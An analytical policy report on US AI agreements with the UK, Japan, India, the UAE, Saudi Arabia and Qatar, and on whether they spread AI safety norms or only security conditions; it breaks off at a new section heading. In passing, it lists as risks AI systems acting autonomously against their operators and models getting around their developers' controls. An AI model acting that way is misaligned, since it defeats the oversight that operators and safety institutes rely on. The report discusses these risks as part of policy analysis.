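# US AI partnerships with the UK, Japan, India and the Gulf states, and their effect on AI safety norms

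## The partnerships, the partners and what counts as a safety norm

Since early 2025 the United States has signed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) with friendly governments, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The agreements cover advanced chips, data centres, joint research, trade in AI products and, in places, defence. Over the same period governments and researchers have been developing practices to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. The best known is testing a new model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. The agreements might spread such practices to the partner countries. They might instead encourage something different, such as light regulation or tighter protection of technology, or have little effect on what the partners would have done anyway.

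### The six partners

Treaties oblige the United States to help defend two of the six partners, the UK as a fellow NATO member and Japan under a 1960 security treaty. India has no military alliance with the United States and has long avoided such commitments, though the US government has called it a "major defense partner" since 2016. The three Gulf states host American forces and buy American weapons but have no mutual defence treaty with the United States. The Strategic Defense Agreement that Saudi Arabia signed in November 2025 is not a treaty, though according to the House Republican Policy Committee it affirms the United States as the kingdom's primary partner.

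The distinction matters for technology as well as for war. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described a school of thought in American policy that favours sharing the most advanced AI with only a few countries. Under this approach, the UK would certainly be included and Japan probably would be. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be excluded because their interests align less closely with American ones and they have stronger ties to American adversaries. A month later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which roughly followed this approach and sorted the world into three tiers for access to chips. India was in the second tier and could buy advanced chips only under licence (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

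Its replacement was more of a market in complementary assets. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* lists what each partner brings: Japan makes semiconductors, the UK has niches in chip design, India has engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and a great deal of state capital. None of these assets is related to a partner's record on AI safety.

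This report calls all six *middle powers*, meaning states that have significant influence in AI supply, money, talent or diplomacy but cannot match the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) uses a similar criterion, starting from the observation that no such state can compete with the two leaders across the whole AI "stack", from minerals and chips up to models and applications. The label is loose, covering both Qatar, with about three million people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion. It fits the UK worst, since the UK has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and diplomats usually use the term for countries more like Canada or Australia. In AI, though, the UK is in the same position as the others. Its most famous laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and British researchers and firms depend heavily on American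 chips and models.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches for states in this position: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two superpowers, pool sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by drawing on several suppliers. A state that signs an American agreement is aligning with the United States, but it can still pursue the other approaches. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against any crippling dependence on the United States even as it signs such agreements.

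### The agreements

The early agreements were bilateral. Since December 2025 the main framework has been Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains. Seven countries signed its founding declaration at the launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. (The Atlantic Council counts eleven, which probably includes some that joined later.) Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026. India signed on 20 February at a ceremony in New Delhi, which Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treats as a sign that ties are mending after a turbulent year. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories and a separate statement on "AI opportunity"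 had 35, by ITIF's count. Of the six partners, only Saudi Arabia has not joined Pax Silica.

| Date | Signatories | Subject | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 February 2025 | US, India | TRUST initiative on strategic technology, with a planned roadmap for AI infrastructure | Joint statement by the two leaders |
| 15 May 2025 | US, UAE | AI Acceleration Partnership: a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, chip supply and protection of the technology | Framework between governments, not a treaty |
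| 18 September 2025 | US, UK | Technology Prosperity Deal: AI, civil nuclear power, fusion, quantum | Memorandum, expressly non-binding; US suspended it in December 2025 |
| 28 October 2025 | US, Japan | Technology Prosperity Deal: AI, quantum, biotechnology, fusion, space, telecommunications | Memorandum, expressly non-binding |
| 18–19 November 2025 | US, Saudi Arabia | Strategic AI Partnership: access to American systems, with protection against adversaries | Memorandum of understanding |
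| 12 December 2025 | US, UK, Japan and four others; Qatar, UAE and India from early 2026 | Pax Silica Declaration: AI supply chains | Non-binding declaration |
| 25 June 2026 | 35 countries, including Qatar and the UAE | AI Opportunity Partnership: regulation that favours innovation, investment, joint exports | Joint statement of intentions |
| November 2026 | US, UK, Japan, India, UAE, Qatar, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore | San Francisco Declaration: protecting sensitive technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse | Declaration; no immediate trade restrictions |

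The agreements commit their signatories to little, as the right-hand column shows. The British deal, set out in full in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, disclaims any legally binding obligation and any commitment to spend money. Either side can leave, with at most 180 days' notice if they cannot agree a date. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) has nearly the same terms. Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* describes Pax Silica as a declaration of intent and not a binding treaty. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories only "support", "plan", "seek" and "aim" to do things. The newest text, the San Francisco Declaration,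 follows the same pattern. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that five working groups will coordinate it.

Non-binding agreements can still give governments leverage, because each side can withhold something the other wants. The British memorandum was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, and the Trump administration used that condition to pause it within three months. According to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025), British officials said the pause came after the Americans had pressed for trade concessions outside technology. Pax Silica may be starting to provide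 similar leverage. Brookings cites a Reuters report of August 2026 on a draft State Department letter that would tell signatories they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target appears to be a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

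What Saudi Arabia has promised is especially hard to determine. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025) names the signatories, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and describes an economic partnership that would use the kingdom's land and energy. In *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*, Kelley reports that White House officials had no further details to give when asked what the memorandum contained.

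### Why chips give Washington leverage

The legally binding terms of these relationships are mostly in export licences rather than in the agreements themselves. An *export licence* is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. An American company applies for one to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The application identifies the item, the quantity, the buyer, the final user and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy, and then refuses the sale or approves it, with or without conditions. A condition might require the buyer to keep the chips at a named site, report on where they are, or turn away certain customers. An exporter that breaks the terms risks fines and prosecution, while a foreign buyer that does so risks losing future shipments, a serious problem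 if its data centre is only half built.

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. American jurisdiction also extends to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item and the destination. BIS keeps lists of countries, and the one that receives the most favourable treatment, Country Group A:5, includes the UK, Japan and, since 2018, India. The Gulf states have faced licence requirements for top-end AI chips since 2023. In one case, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 70,000 such chips to two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi, as the House Republican Policy Committee notes.

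Advanced chips make unusually good leverage because a country cannot build a serious AI industry without *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and few companies can supply it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, at the end of 2024 American firms designed and owned the plurality of the world's high-end AI chips, and China could not make enough for its own needs, let alone for export. Carnegie warned that this would not last indefinitely, but it has already shaped the plans even of Japan, a treaty ally with a strong semiconductor industry. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a national project to build AI models for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster will run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so it will remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

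American companies also depend on other countries, because they could not produce their chips without lithography machines, materials and memory from Japan, South Korea and Europe. A government that finds American terms too burdensome can also turn to Chinese suppliers, at least for less demanding work.

This leverage is why some people first hoped for safety benefits. Carnegie describes a "strategy of leverage", midway between hoarding AI technology and exporting it freely, in which the United States trades access for concessions. Its supporters include people who want to promote international AI safety standards and diplomats who want influence over countries that might otherwise lean towards China. In principle, a licence could require a data centre operator to have its models tested for dangerous abilities, just as it can require an inventory of the chips. That does not mean American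 officials have wanted to use licences this way.

### Safety and security

Officials often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, partly because the terms overlap. Carnegie calls AI safety "a loose term for the management of AI risks", and many governments would treat the risks it lists as matters of national security. These include AI systems that act autonomously against their operators' wishes or help to spread weapons.

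It is more helpful to use *safety norm* narrowly, to mean a shared expectation about preventing harm from AI systems, for instance that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release or report serious incidents. A *security condition* is a requirement that protects chips, data centres or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, diversion or unauthorised use. A data centre with armed guards, screened staff, a full inventory of its chips and no Chinese equipment could satisfy every security condition US officials might set. Its operator could still use it to train a model that gives competent instructions for making a biological weapon, and if nobody tested the model, nobody would find out before release.

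Security and safety overlap in one respect. Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, so a developer that cannot protect the weights cannot credibly promise that the model is safe. Some kinds of safety therefore depend on good security. But security does not restrict what the rightful owner does with the model, and most of the harms that safety norms address can come from that owner.

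National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies with technical staff, do much of the work of finding out what *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, can do. They typically test whether a model can help a novice with steps towards a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or get around the controls its developer has placed on it. They also develop methods of measurement and advise ministers. When founded, they had no power to stop a release and relied on developers for access to models. The UK set up the first institute in November 2023, and the United States and Japan followed within months. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while Japan's kept its name. Both Technology Prosperity Deals include a clause on cooperation with CAISI.

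### How norms spread between states

Political scientists have a fairly well-developed account of how practices spread from one country to another. The standard starting point is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), in which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink defined a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and described its life cycle in three stages. First, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments are persuaded, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades, as others adopt it because they care about their reputation and want to belong among respectable states. In the last stage, officials and professionals take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

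Finnemore and Sikkink thought that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm. They also stressed that some states matter more than others, especially *critical states*, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For the ban on landmines, these included countries that made the mines. The United States is plainly critical for the testing of frontier models, because most of the leading developers are American. An American partnership is therefore a promising way to spread a safety norm only if Washington favours the norm.

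The norm life cycle model explains when norms spread better than it explains how. Other work describes the mechanisms, four of which are relevant to the partnerships.

The bluntest way to spread a safety norm is to attach conditions to something a government wants. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier studied this approach in *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), which covers the central and eastern European countries that hoped to join the EU. In their model, a government adopts an outside rule when the reward exceeds the domestic cost of adopting it. Adoption is more likely when the rule is clear, the reward is large and near, and both the promise of the reward and the threat to withhold it are credible. Chips are a large reward, but a supplier who never makes safety testing a condition cannot obtain it this way.

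Persuasion works by changing beliefs instead of incentives. Jeffrey Checkel argued in *Why Comply?* (2001) that it succeeds most often when the listeners face a new and uncertain problem, hold few fixed views about it, respect the speaker as a member of their own group, and can talk away from political pressure. These conditions describe a meeting between engineers from two safety institutes fairly well, but a summit less well.

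Governments also imitate one another without being pressured or persuaded. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), a study of organisations rather than states, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell observed that organisations unsure of what to do tend to copy those that look successful. A country that sets up an AI safety institute because the UK has one may be doing the same. Imitators often adopt a formal structure but carry on as before, which sociologists, following John Meyer and Brian Rowan, call decoupling.

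The fourth mechanism needs no decision by the receiving government. Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) argued that the design of software regulates what people can do with it, much as law does. If an American developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, it will normally refuse them in Abu Dhabi as it does in Ohio. Supporters of AI exports make a similar claim about values in general; Carnegie quotes the researcher Dean Ball as saying that AI systems carry cultural and political values. This may well make users in the partner country safer, but their government has adopted no safety norm, and the protection disappears if the developer changes its policy or the users switch to another model.

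### A test for transmission

Here, *transmission* means that a partner adopts a practice it would not have adopted without the partnership. Nobody can observe what a government would otherwise have done, so a claim of transmission needs indirect evidence. A practice counts as transmitted if it is new to the partner, it was adopted after the partnership began, evidence traces it to the partnership, and it concerns harm from AI systems.

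Each requirement excludes something that might be mistaken for success. British testing of frontier models is not new, because it began two years before the Technology Prosperity Deal. India's AI Safety Institute came too early to count, since India announced it in January 2025, about two weeks before the earliest agreement in the table. If an Emirati company starts to audit its chips because an American licence requires it, the change meets the first three requirements but fails the fourth.

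Tracing is the hardest of the four because a practice that appears after an agreement may have other causes, such as domestic politics, European law, an alarming incident or the developers' own policies. Useful evidence would be a licence term that requires the practice, official wording that closely follows an American text, or testimony from the people who made the decision. The mechanisms above help show where to look. Conditions should appear in licences and contracts, while practices adopted through persuasion should continue after the reward ends.

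The test is strict and can miss some effects. A partnership might lead a government to keep a practice it would otherwise have dropped, and this would not count as new. Partners can also influence the United States. Where a text is secret, as with the Saudi memorandum, finding no evidence of transmission is a weaker sign that none took place than it would be for the UK or Japan.

How far adoption goes also matters. A government adopts a norm in words when it signs a statement in favour of testing, and in institutions when it gives a body the staff, budget and authority to test. The norm is adopted in conduct when that body tests models and a developer fixes or holds back a model because of the results. These steps can happen out of order, and a government can stop at any of them. For example, a developer might submit its models to a foreign institute for years before its own government makes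 any statement on testing.

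## Three views of what the partnerships do for safety

The people who write about or run these partnerships disagree about how they affect AI safety. Some analysts in Washington think that countries will accept audits and oversight to get American chips, and will keep up the practice afterwards. The Trump administration wants the partnerships to spread trusted suppliers and light regulation, and expects safety to come from companies and technical standards. Other analysts worry that relying on Washington makes it harder for partners to set their own safety rules, and want the partners to build shared capacity. Most of these writers care more about competition with China or national independence than about safety in the narrow sense, so readers often have to work out what their arguments mean for safety.

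### Oversight in exchange for chips

Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, makes the fullest case for using chips as leverage. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, he argues that the Gulf deals could let the United States influence international AI rules through the data centres themselves. Whoever operates a data centre's cloud software controls who can log in, what they can run and what records the system keeps. If an American company does this work, or a local company does it to American requirements, the data centre operates with some transparency and accountability, whatever local law requires. Chavez accepts that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not democracies, but he thinks the arrangements could still become models for other politically difficult places.

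Egan (2025) reaches a similar position in *Global Compute and National Security*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). She argues that the country that leads in deploying compute around the world will have great influence over the rules and norms for using it, so the United States should move from mainly restricting exports to promoting them under safeguards. The most advanced training would stay in the United States and its closest allies, and other partners would get computing power a step below that. The UK, with Australia, would become a trusted frontier partner. The Gulf states would get secure data centres, with limits to keep them from overtaking the United States, and India would get a tailored agreement between governments that draws it closer to Washington. Egan also wants American officials to work through international standards bodies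 on data-centre security and risk management, partly to make the rules more legitimate.

Chavez's best example is Microsoft's partnership with G42, the UAE's leading AI company. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is a contract between companies despite its name, though both governments helped negotiate it. Neither company has published the text, but it reportedly requires them to follow American export law, raise security standards and prevent diversion of the technology. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek penalties through arbitration in London instead of in Emirati courts. Five months after the investment was announced, the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft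 operates in the UAE.

G42 also went further than the contract required. It removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms and promised to screen business partners against an American list of restricted parties. Chavez treats these as the company's own decisions, though geopolitics influenced them. They are an encouraging sign that a partner can adopt American practices as its own, but a company hoping to buy many more chips would probably do the same. It will be hard to tell which explanation is right while G42 is still seeking those chips.

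All these practices concern security, but Chavez's recommendations come nearer to safety. He wants Washington to decide access on published criteria, including a partner's strategic alignment, the strength of its institutions, the size of the deployment and its intended use. The last would let officials refuse chips for mass surveillance, for example. Where local institutions cannot support credible oversight, he would add monitoring of the systems while they run. This might also reveal that someone was training an unusually large model, which a safety institute would want to know. Arrangements built for security could therefore include safety requirements too. The case for leverage depends most on the premise that American officials will choose to add such requirements, and the deals Chavez examined give little sign that they will.

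Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a June 2026 workshop that Stanford researchers held with the Carnegie Endowment, describes an explicit bargain over safety. Under it, the United States could promise other countries dependable access to the best models in return for commitments on safety and security. Many of these countries could meet most of their needs with cheaper or open models, according to the memo, but would still want the best ones for a few purposes.

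The memo acknowledges the obstacles. Many countries do not trust American assurances, and a country without that trust can rely on a promise only as far as it can retaliate if the United States breaks it. The bargain therefore looks most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India with its data. In much of the world, catastrophic risk is also less of a concern than jobs and development. A government that does not share the concern about catastrophic risk might sign the safety commitment to join and then do little to carry it out, which sociologists call decoupling.

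### Whether Washington has given the leverage away

Chavez doubts that the Gulf deals will work as he hopes. When he wrote in October 2025, only the Microsoft–G42 partnership had a binding contract of this kind, and it seemed to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates. Stargate UAE, the planned ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, came under a general framework between the US and UAE governments but had no equivalent contract. The two big projects of Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, had no public oversight arrangement beyond ordinary export controls and the companies' own compliance systems. In one of them, Humain is to run Nvidia's chips itself and train national models on them.

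A project like that could slip out of American influence without anyone breaking a rule. Chavez imagines an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each change looks minor, but together they make the site much larger than anything American officials reviewed. Practices can drift in the same way. Once a partner trains its own models in its own data centre, Americans see little of how or why it does so, and it may gradually adopt practices on data, transparency and military use that Washington never wanted. Chavez calls this "norm divergence". It becomes more likely as partners grow more capable, and it is close to the opposite of what he hopes the partnerships will achieve.

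Chavez found no central body in Washington responsible for monitoring how partners use exported AI technology. The Commerce Department has a programme that approves foreign data-centre operators in advance, subject to audits and regular reports, but as far as he could tell no Gulf company had joined it. Officials can revoke a licence, but usually only after the harm is done, and doing so is expensive and politically damaging.

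Influence can also run from the Gulf to the United States. Gulf investors help fund American AI companies and their infrastructure. Chavez suggests that the companies might compromise on governance or human rights to keep that money, and that it could sway American export decisions.

Supporters of leverage disagree about how much of it is left. Egan, writing soon after the Gulf announcements of May 2025, welcomed them as decisive action and wanted the administration to build a wider strategy around them. Chavez is more worried. The administration announced the projects first and left the detailed security terms for later, which is a weak way to bargain. In a note to the version of his brief on CSET's website, he also criticises the administration's decision to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. He warns that taking payment in cash dilutes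 the government's strategic leverage and makes it normal to transfer advanced technology with little oversight.

The UAE's exemption of July 2026 lets certain Emirati parties receive advanced chips without a licence (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). It fits either account. BIS justified it in the Federal Register (2026) as recognition of the country's commitment to export controls, but it also leaves officials with fewer licences to attach conditions to. In Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's terms, rewarding good conduct makes the promise of rewards more credible, but doing so early can weaken the threat to withhold them.

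### Trusted suppliers and light regulation

Two officials have presented much of the administration's public case. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Jacob Helberg is the under secretary of state for economic affairs and the architect of Pax Silica.

Their argument starts from the harm of going without AI. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Kratsios warned that developing countries were falling behind at a decisive moment. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he urged them to use AI in health care, education, energy, farming and public services. On this reasoning, delay also does harm. If slow approval keeps a good diagnostic tool out of a rural clinic, patients suffer, but that harm won't appear in any register of AI incidents. Kratsios concluded that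 governments should reject global governance of AI, because adoption cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control".

Helberg sees the main danger in who supplies the technology. In a January 2026 talk, recorded in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he said that America's opponents were turning AI supply chains into tools of political coercion and using dependency "as a leash". He argued that countries planning to integrate their supply chains therefore need to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He did not want to learn one day that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. He also said the United States has to win market share so that American-led systems become the global default. Chavez partly shares this concern. He notes that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu will not wait while American officials deliberate,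 so he wants the safeguards he proposes to be quick.

On this view, regulation slows the people who build things. Helberg told his audience that the administration was working to deregulate in coordination with its partners, and that the private sector was "in the driver's seat". He listed a "pro-innovation agenda on AI" among the policy aims of Pax Silica, alongside protecting infrastructure and sensitive technology. If a partner relaxes its AI rules as a result, the partnership has changed that country's behaviour by spreading a preference for light regulation, not a safety norm.

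Helberg's *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* adds an economic argument against national AI projects. He criticises the idea, which he attributes to the United Nations, that every country needs a minimum of its own computers, data and models. If forty governments each subsidise a national champion, he argues, they will end up with forty small copies of last year's technology. His example is 5G mobile networks, where the United States had no national maker of the core equipment, so it bought the equipment from allies and built the software and services on top. He thinks countries should likewise find the best AI technology among partners they trust and use it to invent something new.

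The administration does address safety, but it expects others to provide most of it. Buyers protect themselves by choosing trusted vendors, whose systems will not contain a back door for an adversary. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would help develop secure and interoperable standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The standards were meant to give the public confidence in the technology. Testing is voluntary. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that an executive order, signed around the start of June, asks developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Some technology companies had reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period.

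There is a reasonable case for this approach. Developers know their own models better than any ministry, technical standards are easier to revise than laws, and a company that sells to hospitals and governments has a commercial interest in being reliable. The approach depends most on the premise that trusted companies will keep their products safe without being compelled to. A vendor's loyalty is good evidence about the risk of spying and sabotage, but much weaker evidence about what a new model will do in a criminal's hands. The lobbying over the executive order suggests that companies do not always welcome tests for that kind of misuse.

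The administration is also less united than its speeches suggest. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* compares Kratsios, who accepts that partners want control of their own infrastructure, data and policies, with Helberg, who calls most of that ambition a trap. The difference matters for safety because a country with "sovereign policies" could presumably regulate AI strictly, while coordinated deregulation favors looser rules. The essay points out that neither official explains what assurance a partner has that American technology will stay available. That question became urgent in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order against foreign access led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 model for every customer.

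Pax Silica, the administration's main partnership initiative, has so far produced little to judge. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, considers it the best available means of keeping American technological leadership. But he found few tangible outcomes by the summer of 2026, and he warns that partners will lose interest if they see no clear benefits. The projects he describes include a training programme with Stanford University, a logistics scheme that starts in Panama, an industrial park in the Philippines and an investment fund. The Panama scheme could help to enforce export controls by tracking chips. None of the projects involves testing models for dangerous abilities.

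### Dependence and shared capacity

The argument for more independence rests on the fact that a customer with only one supplier is careful not to annoy it. Chatham House's paper on middle powers acknowledges that aligning with a superpower brings speed, stability and access to the best technology. It describes the UAE as having aligned from a position of strength, using its capital and energy to win concessions. It also warns that aligned states may have to adopt the superpower's standards, regulations and values even where these conflict with what they want at home. A government in that position could decide, even without an explicit threat, that a new testing requirement was not worth the trouble.

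Rules also need people who can enforce them. A ministry that cannot examine a model has to take the developer's word for what it does. Chatham House therefore advises even closely aligned states to keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign systems. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management" and thinks Europe has relied far too heavily on regulation and built too little.

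Alignment with the US may also fail a partner when it most needs help. In a June 2026 comment, Chatham House discusses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. UK AISI was among the few foreign bodies that could examine the model, and most governments could not find out what it might do to their networks. Hosting American data centres would not have helped them much, because building AI infrastructure does little to defend against cyberattacks.

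As a remedy, Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each controls how it uses the results. They would keep working within Pax Silica where their interests match American ones and build separate capacity where they do not. Public purchasing would fund much of this. EU public authorities alone spend about 2 trillion euros a year, compared with the 10 billion euros of public money available for the Union's planned AI "gigafactories". Brookings wants governments to commit part of such spending jointly, especially in hospitals, power grids, transport and telecommunications, where reliability and control matter more than price. Brookings presents the plan mainly as industrial policy, but it could also give safety rules some force, because a developer that ignores one country's guidance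 might be less willing to ignore test results that a dozen health services require before they buy.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Liu (2026) suggests a way for countries to cooperate without agreeing on a single law. Small coalitions of countries that hold different parts of the supply chain would aim for "functional equivalence", in which different regulations and technical measures achieve the same level of security and accountability. For example, the UK might rely on government testing and Japan on guidance to companies, and each could accept the other's results. This would suit countries whose legal systems and politics differ as much as these do.

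For emergencies, Chatham House would strengthen an existing loose network in which the EU, the UK, Japan, Kenya and others share information about AI risks. The network has no mandate for political action. Chatham House would have it share warnings and support rapid response teams. It also thinks that countries could bargain with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies need customers' trust and would suffer from a widespread disruption.

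*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in May 2026, proposes that allies help the United States compete with China and insist on continued access to frontier AI in return. It also proposes that they demand to see the specifications that govern how AI systems in the US government behave, and argue that powerful military AI should obey international law. The essay urges them to press these demands early, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

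The weakest part of the argument that independence would improve safety is the assumption that governments would use their independence for that purpose. The Stanford memo found that debates about AI sovereignty rarely deal with catastrophic risks. People in these debates worry mostly about dependence, market concentration and political subordination. Even the loss of access to Fable 5 caused more alarm abroad about an American "kill switch" than about what the model could do. The Brookings paper itself discusses robots and procurement much more than dangerous models. Independent capacity could also add to the danger, since a coalition that trained its own frontier model would join a race that already worries safety researchers.

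An independent project also faces a practical difficulty. Brookings expects that Washington might respond with licence conditions on chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships. The UK, Japan and the Gulf states all rely on American military power, so they would feel the security pressure sooner than most.

### The case for integration

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that allies would gain more influence by making themselves useful to American AI than by trying to do without it. One reason he gives, in *Import Imperatives*, is that middle powers lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build frontier models, and even their boldest projects would only match last year's American capacity. He sees a greater danger in a national champion that fails slowly, because a government that has put a few hundred million into one will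 keep waiting for results and may push hospitals and ministries to use an inferior product to support it.

He proposes that governments import frontier AI under framework agreements with several developers. The terms should address three risks, each of which needs a different remedy. A supplier might raise prices, so buyers should avoid systems that work with only one company's models. It might ration computing power when supplies are short, as oil exporters do with oil, so buyers should draw on data centres in several countries. Or it might cut a country off completely. No government can fully insure against that at a bearable price, but it could run its most sensitive applications in its own secure facilities and help keep a second-rank developer in business among close allies as a fallback.

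A partner can offer electricity and building sites in return. American developers are short of computing power, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to complete a gigawatt data centre within one to two years could ask for the same models the American market gets. The developers would then have contracts to honour and money at stake, and would lobby Washington on their hosts' behalf. He prefers deals with developers to agreements with the US government, which tend to expand into other subjects. In the British talks, for example, the Americans brought up food safety standards.

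In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers can no longer steer American or Chinese AI development by regulation. His main example is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. He expects that a developer that found any requirement too burdensome would quickly enlist the US administration to resist it. He thinks such laws worked better when AI was a technical matter that few politicians watched. His advice, unwelcome to many safety advocates, is that those in middle powers should work on resilience, such as defences against AI-assisted crime and biological attack. These countries may suffer from misuse early, and they can reduce the damage without anyone's permission. He thinks they might influence AI development again one day, but only if they first become strong.

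Leicht and Ball (2026) make the positive case in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Leicht and Brookings disagree less than their language suggests. Both expect allies to keep buying American technology, and both want them to have several suppliers and a fallback. They differ over how much of the remaining effort should go into independent capacity. Leicht's proposals would give allies more influence over access than over safety. A country that secures the same models as the American market gets the safeguards built for that market and has no say in them. He expects Washington to set security standards, including on ties with China, that partners would have to meet before getting access to the most restricted models. These security conditions would leave safety norms unchanged.

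The events of June 2026 shook Leicht's confidence. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he still calls integration the "best shot", but he concedes that no economic incentive truly binds the current administration and that no ally can fully rely on American frontier AI. If the frontier matters as much as some people fear and Washington stays as volatile as it has been, he thinks only a jointly owned frontier model would make allies secure. He estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about three million advanced chips. The EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. He doubts that the UK or Japan would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and Washington could offer them better terms to stay out.

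guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, answers that allies could instead pool their positions in the supply chain and bargain for access together. It would be a far cheaper project, but it could fail for the same reason, since the United States could pick off members one by one.

### Questions that evidence can answer

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much a country should give up for independence, and evidence will not settle that. But the people involved also make different predictions, which can be compared with what governments and companies have done. Seven questions matter most.

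- What do the signed texts commit governments to? If leverage works as Chavez hopes, one would expect at least some of them to mention testing, incident reporting or other protection against harm. Helberg's priorities would produce texts about supply chains and innovation. Clauses that limit how partners may regulate would support those who fear dependence.
- What do the conditions on chips require? Security terms alone would show that partners accept oversight in return for access. A duty to test models would show that chips can buy safety practices too.
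- Is access dependable? Leicht's bargain and the administration's export policy both need partners to believe that it is. A pattern of sudden interruptions, or of exemptions for close allies, would be more telling than a single incident.
- Does technical cooperation survive political change? If joint work stops when a trade dispute begins, it was probably part of the bargain all along.
- Do military partners share limits on how they use AI? Armed forces that train and fight together have practical reasons to agree on rules, and Chavez's criterion of intended use would apply here most directly. Allies could equally share the systems and leave each country to set its own limits.
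- What do partners do at home? A government that passes binding safety rules after it signs an American agreement would be hard to describe as captive. One that drops a planned law might be yielding to Washington, or might have changed its mind for domestic reasons, so the timing and the officials' own explanations matter.
- Can partners act without Washington? Chatham House and Liu think small coalitions can, while Leicht expects little from them on frontier development. A joint declaration would prove less than a shared test that led a developer to change a model.

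## What the joint declarations say about safety

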